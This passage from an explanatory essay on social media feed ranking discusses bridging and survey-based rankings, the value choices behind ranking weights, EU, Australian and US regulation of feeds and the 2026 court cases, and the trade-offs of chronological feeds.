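Surveys are harder for users to game, because the platform decides whom to ask. Writers can still learn to produce work that people feel they ought to approve of but few people want to reread, such as inspirational stories.

Gaming a ranking based on bridging may do less harm than gaming one based on comments. A writer who wants approval from both sides has to avoid insulting either, which would be an improvement even if the motive were cynical. The likely drawbacks are bland posts and too few posts about contested subjects. Writers could also fake approval with accounts that pretend to belong to the other side, although that takes more work than recruiting their own supporters. None of this has been properly tested, because writers had no reason to adapt to a browser extension that a few thousand people were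 using.

Combining signals probably helps, because a post then has to do well on several measures at once. But it also makes the formula harder for outsiders to understand and gives the company more weights to choose.

### Who decides what counts as good

Someone has to decide that compassion raises a post's score and moral outrage lowers it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic gave each of the six good qualities a weight of 1/6 and moral outrage a weight of −1/18. The researchers had a sensible technical reason for reducing the weight on outrage, which was that its classifier overlapped with two others, but as a result fearmongering lowers a post's score three times as much as outrage does. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out posts that were too pessimistic, using cut-offs that team members set by looking at examples. Such a cut-off could exclude a well-founded warning about a flood or a failing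 bank. A penalty on outrage can likewise lower the rank of posts where outrage is the right response to what a government or a company has done.

Even when a platform ranks posts by users' survey answers, the company still writes the questions. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. They cite former Facebook employees who claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey mainly gave the company a more popular reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote.

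Bridging ranks posts by whether people on opposing sides both like them, so the company doesn't have to say which posts are good. But the company does have to choose which divide to use. A post that appeals to both Democrats and Republicans may not appeal to both rich and poor people, or to both natives and immigrants. Bridging also gives each side something close to a veto. If one party's supporters refuse to believe an accurate report about their candidate, the report gets a low score regardless of its quality. A platform could limit the damage by combining bridging with a rating for accuracy, but someone would then have to judge accuracy.

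Whether a feed should try to reduce polarisation is also open to question. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to support for violence or undemocratic behaviour, and their own experiment found no change in support for violence. A company willing to adjust how warmly people feel towards a party could later choose to adjust other attitudes instead. A company can more easily defend favouring posts that users say they value, and then checking the effect on polarisation, than targeting users' political feelings directly.

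Ranking by engagement raises the same problems. A company that shows people more outrage because outrage gets replies is also influencing politics, but nobody has had to defend the decision. The realistic comparison is between values a company writes down and values that result from whatever keeps people engaged.

Users could decide some of what their feeds prioritize if they had a real choice of rankings. Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are working on GreenEarth, open-source software for building alternative feeds on Bluesky and related apps. But in 2022, only 1% to 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. If people are as unlikely to switch to new rankings, whoever sets the default will still be choosing for most of them.

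## What laws and courts have required of feed ranking

Several governments now regulate how feeds work. Most of their laws cover matters related to engagement, such as the use of personal data to select posts, the way users switch between feeds, or features that make an app hard to put down. The laws rarely mention engagement as an objective, and a platform can often comply while still ranking by it.

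### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, deals with ranking in three main ways. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not require them to publish the weights, so in the example of the photograph and the argument, a user who knew only that the system predicted likes and comments could not tell which post would come first.

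Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms can comply by showing posts in chronological order or by ranking them by how much engagement they have had from all users. In 2023, TikTok took an approach similar to the second when it began offering European users who switch off personalisation a feed of videos popular in their area and around the world. This kind of ranking does not require predicting what each person will do, but it still rewards engagement. It could also give very active users more influence over what everyone else sees.

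The largest platforms must also assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create, and take reasonable steps to reduce them (Articles 34 and 35). These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections and people's mental wellbeing, and companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Of the three provisions, this comes closest to requiring a company to check whether its objective serves users and society. Independent auditors and regulators review the assessment, but the company writes it. The company could truthfully report that an experiment found no effect on polarisation even if the experiment was far too small to detect one.

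The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. This access may prove as useful as the assessments, because outside studies of the 2018 change had to use substitutes for internal data, such as whether people used the internet.

### How Europe has enforced it

In February 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and adapting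 the recommender system. TikTok called the findings categorically false and said it would challenge them.

The Commission sets out its case in a preliminary finding, and the company can reply before any final decision. The Commission can impose a fine, of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, only in a final decision. It has also been investigating claims that Meta's products are addictive to children, according to Business Standard's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026).

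The signs of compulsive use that the Commission listed are records of behaviour. A platform that ranks by engagement might count a teenager's tenth visit of the night as a success, whereas the Commission treats it as a possible sign of compulsive use. Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows that records of use can't settle which it is, so a regulator might also require platforms to survey users.

Regulators have complained that platforms did not make the option to switch off profiling simple enough, according to *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible feed without profiling. Meta also had to stop the apps from reverting to the profiled feed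 when users closed them or moved to another section. The company disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal.

An option to turn off profiling may have little effect if the app doesn't remember the user's choice. Suppose all users open the app ten times a day, and 10% of them want a feed without profiling. If the app remembers their choice, that feed accounts for 10% of all visits. If the app forgets the choice after each visit, and these users switch back only once a day, the share falls to 1%. The company could then cite that figure as evidence that hardly anyone wants the feed.

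### Australia's choice of default

Australia's government announced its own plan on September 8, 2026, as part of a draft law called the Digital Duty of Care. The government's text differs from two descriptions of the plan that circulated afterward. Press reports mostly called it a right to opt out of the algorithm, which suggests that anyone who did nothing would keep the algorithm. Other accounts gave the impression that everyone would get a chronological feed by default.

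According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice of default feed. Users can opt in to a feed that includes personalised recommendations, or opt out and see the friends and creators they follow. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said users could change their minds as often as they liked, according to a press conference transcript published by the Australian Government. Asked why she hadn't chosen an opt-in model, she called the plan "a neutral choice".

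The plan therefore requires a choice between two defaults. It applies to people over 16, since younger Australians are not allowed to have accounts. In April the Greens, a smaller party, introduced a rival bill that would have allowed algorithms in feeds only for people who asked for them (Australian Greens, *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails*, 2026).

The promise also does not guarantee a chronological feed. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. Unless the detailed rules prevent it, a platform could rank all the posts from accounts a user follows by how many comments it predicts each will get.

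The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), contained less than the announcement promised. It gave the minister the power to require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how features such as recommendations work for them, but it did not itself require a choice of feeds. The law firm Mallesons discussed this gap under the heading "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way".

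The draft also broadly defined a "recommender feature" as the ability to select and display material by reference to any information associated with a user's account. Read literally, this covers a feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account. The draft classed every recommender feature as having "negative behavioural impacts", along with endless feeds and displays of how many people have viewed a post. The experiments on wellbeing don't show that every recommender system harms its users, though a legislature can reasonably assume harm in order to put the burden of managing a feature on companies.

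Parliament passed an amended version on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate, according to WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law*. The broader duty takes effect after 12 months. GeekRadar reports that the government is still consulting on which services must offer the feed choice and how the controls should work, so the vote did not immediately give users new controls. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

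The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to the greater of that amount and 5% of a company's global revenue. They also gave users the right to sue companies, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions*. DIGI, an industry group, objected that the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). Some industry groups also warned that platforms might remove too much content to avoid punishment.

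Large penalties can make it cheaper for a company to change its ranking. In the earlier example, a ranking that was good for society cost the platform $6 million a year. If keeping the old ranking carried a 10% chance each year of a $100 million fine, the expected cost of keeping it would be $10 million a year, so switching would be cheaper. But this works only if the law covers the harm. UTS (2026) argued that the Australian draft's idea of a safe online environment was too narrow to cover, in practice, risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European law. A ranking that made voters despise each other without showing them anything illegal might therefore not breach any duty in Australia.

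The draft's rules on risk assessment may matter more than the choice of feeds. A company would have to assess risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new ones. It would also have to record how well it expected its safeguards to work and why. If such a rule had applied in 2018, Facebook would have had to write down the risks of rewarding comments, or at least those the law covered, before it launched MSI. A regulator could have asked to see the document.

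### American laws on feeds for minors

In the United States, the main laws about personalised feeds come from the states and protect minors. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, and with exceptions, the term covers feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or the user's device. New York's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025, and that state's restrictions begin 180 days after the rules become final.

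These laws are based on the assumptions that personalisation is what makes a feed hard to leave, and that a parent can judge better than a child whether to accept a personalised feed. They don't prohibit ranking by engagement as such, so a list of the most popular posts could still be legal if it were the same for everyone.

| Rule | What the platform must do | Could the resulting feed still rank by engagement? |
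|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Offer an option without profiling | Yes, by everyone's combined engagement |
| Australia's announced plan | Let users choose a default feed from followed accounts | Yes, unless the detailed rules specify the order |
| California and New York | Get a parent's consent before giving minors a personalised feed | Yes, by everyone's combined engagement |

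Companies have challenged such laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show, much as a newspaper does when it chooses articles. The majority said it was not deciding whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave and applies none of the platform's own standards.

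A feed that ranked purely by engagement would come close to that open case. The more a company adds quality ratings and other judgements about what is good, the easier it is to argue that the ranking is its own speech. A company therefore has reason to emphasise its editorial choices when defending its feed in court, but would rather say that it only gives people what they want when accused of political bias.

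In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let most of California's law stand but blocked a provision on displaying like counts to minors. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, had argued that the restriction on feeds was unconstitutional in general. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, which can differ between platforms, so it did not decide whether the restriction is constitutional for any particular feed. In November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits against the law, in which courts can examine individual algorithms.

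### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued social media companies in American courts. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have focused on how the companies designed their products.

The first jury trial in the personal injury cases began in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that using YouTube from age 6 and Instagram from age 9 had led to compulsive use and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants.

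Her lawyers argued that the companies had deliberately built products that children would find hard to stop using. They showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set goals of increasing time spent on the company's apps by double-digit percentages. A later document gave milestones for Instagram of 40 minutes of daily use in 2023 and 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg testified that the company had moved away from such goals. The documents concern the company's aims for total use, not the formula that orders posts.

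In March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million in damages, half of it as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. This was a civil finding of liability, not a criminal conviction, although Information Age describes the companies as having been found "guilty". Both companies disputed the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal. The day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had sued the company, accusing it of misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children.

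A verdict determines liability and does not settle a scientific question. Under the civil standard, the Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one person's suffering. Its verdict is compatible with the small average effects that experiments have found in adults, because a small average can conceal serious harm to a few people. A verdict for the companies would have been equally poor evidence that their products were safe for most teenagers.

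The case also reveals little about engagement ranking in particular. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw. The jurors were judging a combination of features such as infinite scroll, automatic play and notifications, all of which a chronological feed can also have.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states, according to Business Standard. It also agreed to limit how long young people can scroll and to require a parent's consent before they can switch off certain safety settings. A scrolling limit reduces exposure to a feed, whatever the feed's objective. If a feed becomes harmful mainly when people stay longer than they intended, a limit could help them without anyone having to find a better ranking formula. It would not fix the problem if the harm comes from which posts appear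 first.

### What a chronological feed would change

A chronological feed does not rank posts by predicted engagement, so the company no longer has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and users can easily understand why a post is at the top. Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit preferred the chronological selection of political tweets, and the chronological feed on Bluesky contained less outrage than the one ranked by engagement.

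A chronological feed also removes any ranking for purposes other than engagement, such as quality. In the 2020 election experiment, Facebook users who switched to a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less incivility. A law that requires a chronological feed and forbids quality ranking could therefore expose some people to more of the material its supporters dislike.

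A chronological feed gives accounts an incentive to post often. Suppose a user follows 40 friends who each post every other day and two news pages that each post 30 times a day. The friends produce 20 posts a day and the pages 60, so two of the 42 accounts fill 75% of the feed. If one page doubles its output, its share rises from 38% to 55%, even if the extra posts are worthless. The platform could limit each account to three posts a day in the feed, which would cut the pages to 6 posts out of 26. But someone would have to choose the limit, and the feed would no longer be purely chronological.

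Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that a chronological feed also doesn't remove the accounts people followed because of the algorithm. A new user who chooses a following feed on the first day avoids this problem but may have nobody to follow. Australia's plan covers both new and existing users, and the same choice could affect the two groups quite differently.

It is uncertain how many people would opt out. Few Twitter users left the algorithmic feed, but they had to find the setting themselves, so their behaviour may not predict how people respond to a notification that asks everybody to choose. In The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, worries that social media encourages an "inertia" that would keep many people on their current feed. Most of the experts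 in the article thought an opt-in law would have worked better but would have provoked a fiercer reaction from the companies. Much will depend on the notification, and the government's announcement did not specify which feed people get if they dismiss it without choosing.

The strongest argument for requiring the option is that it lets people act on a considered preference. Someone who can't stop scrolling at ten in the evening may be able to choose a different feed in the morning, provided the app keeps that choice in place. The argument holds without evidence that chronological feeds improve the average person's wellbeing, but it depends on there being no unrelated penalty for leaving the algorithm. Journalists at the Canberra press conference said that some platforms in Europe gave people who switched a stripped-down version, without instant messaging for example, and asked what would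 stop companies from doing the same in Australia. Wells did not point to a specific rule against it.

Letting users choose their feed is a weaker remedy for harms to society. If 10% of users choose a feed of accounts they follow, political parties and publishers will still write for the 90% who don't, and the 10% will see those posts too. The people most drawn to hostile posts may be the least likely to switch. Requiring chronological feeds for everyone would change the incentives of people who post, but it would take useful recommendations away from users who want them and reward whoever posts most.

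Legislators could also require a choice among several kinds of ranking. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, describes how a news organisation might run a feed of verified reporting and a university might run one that highlights research. Users could keep different feeds for different purposes. Bluesky already allows this. The September draft would have let the Australian minister require something similar, because the minister could specify a tool by the amount or kind of control it gives users.
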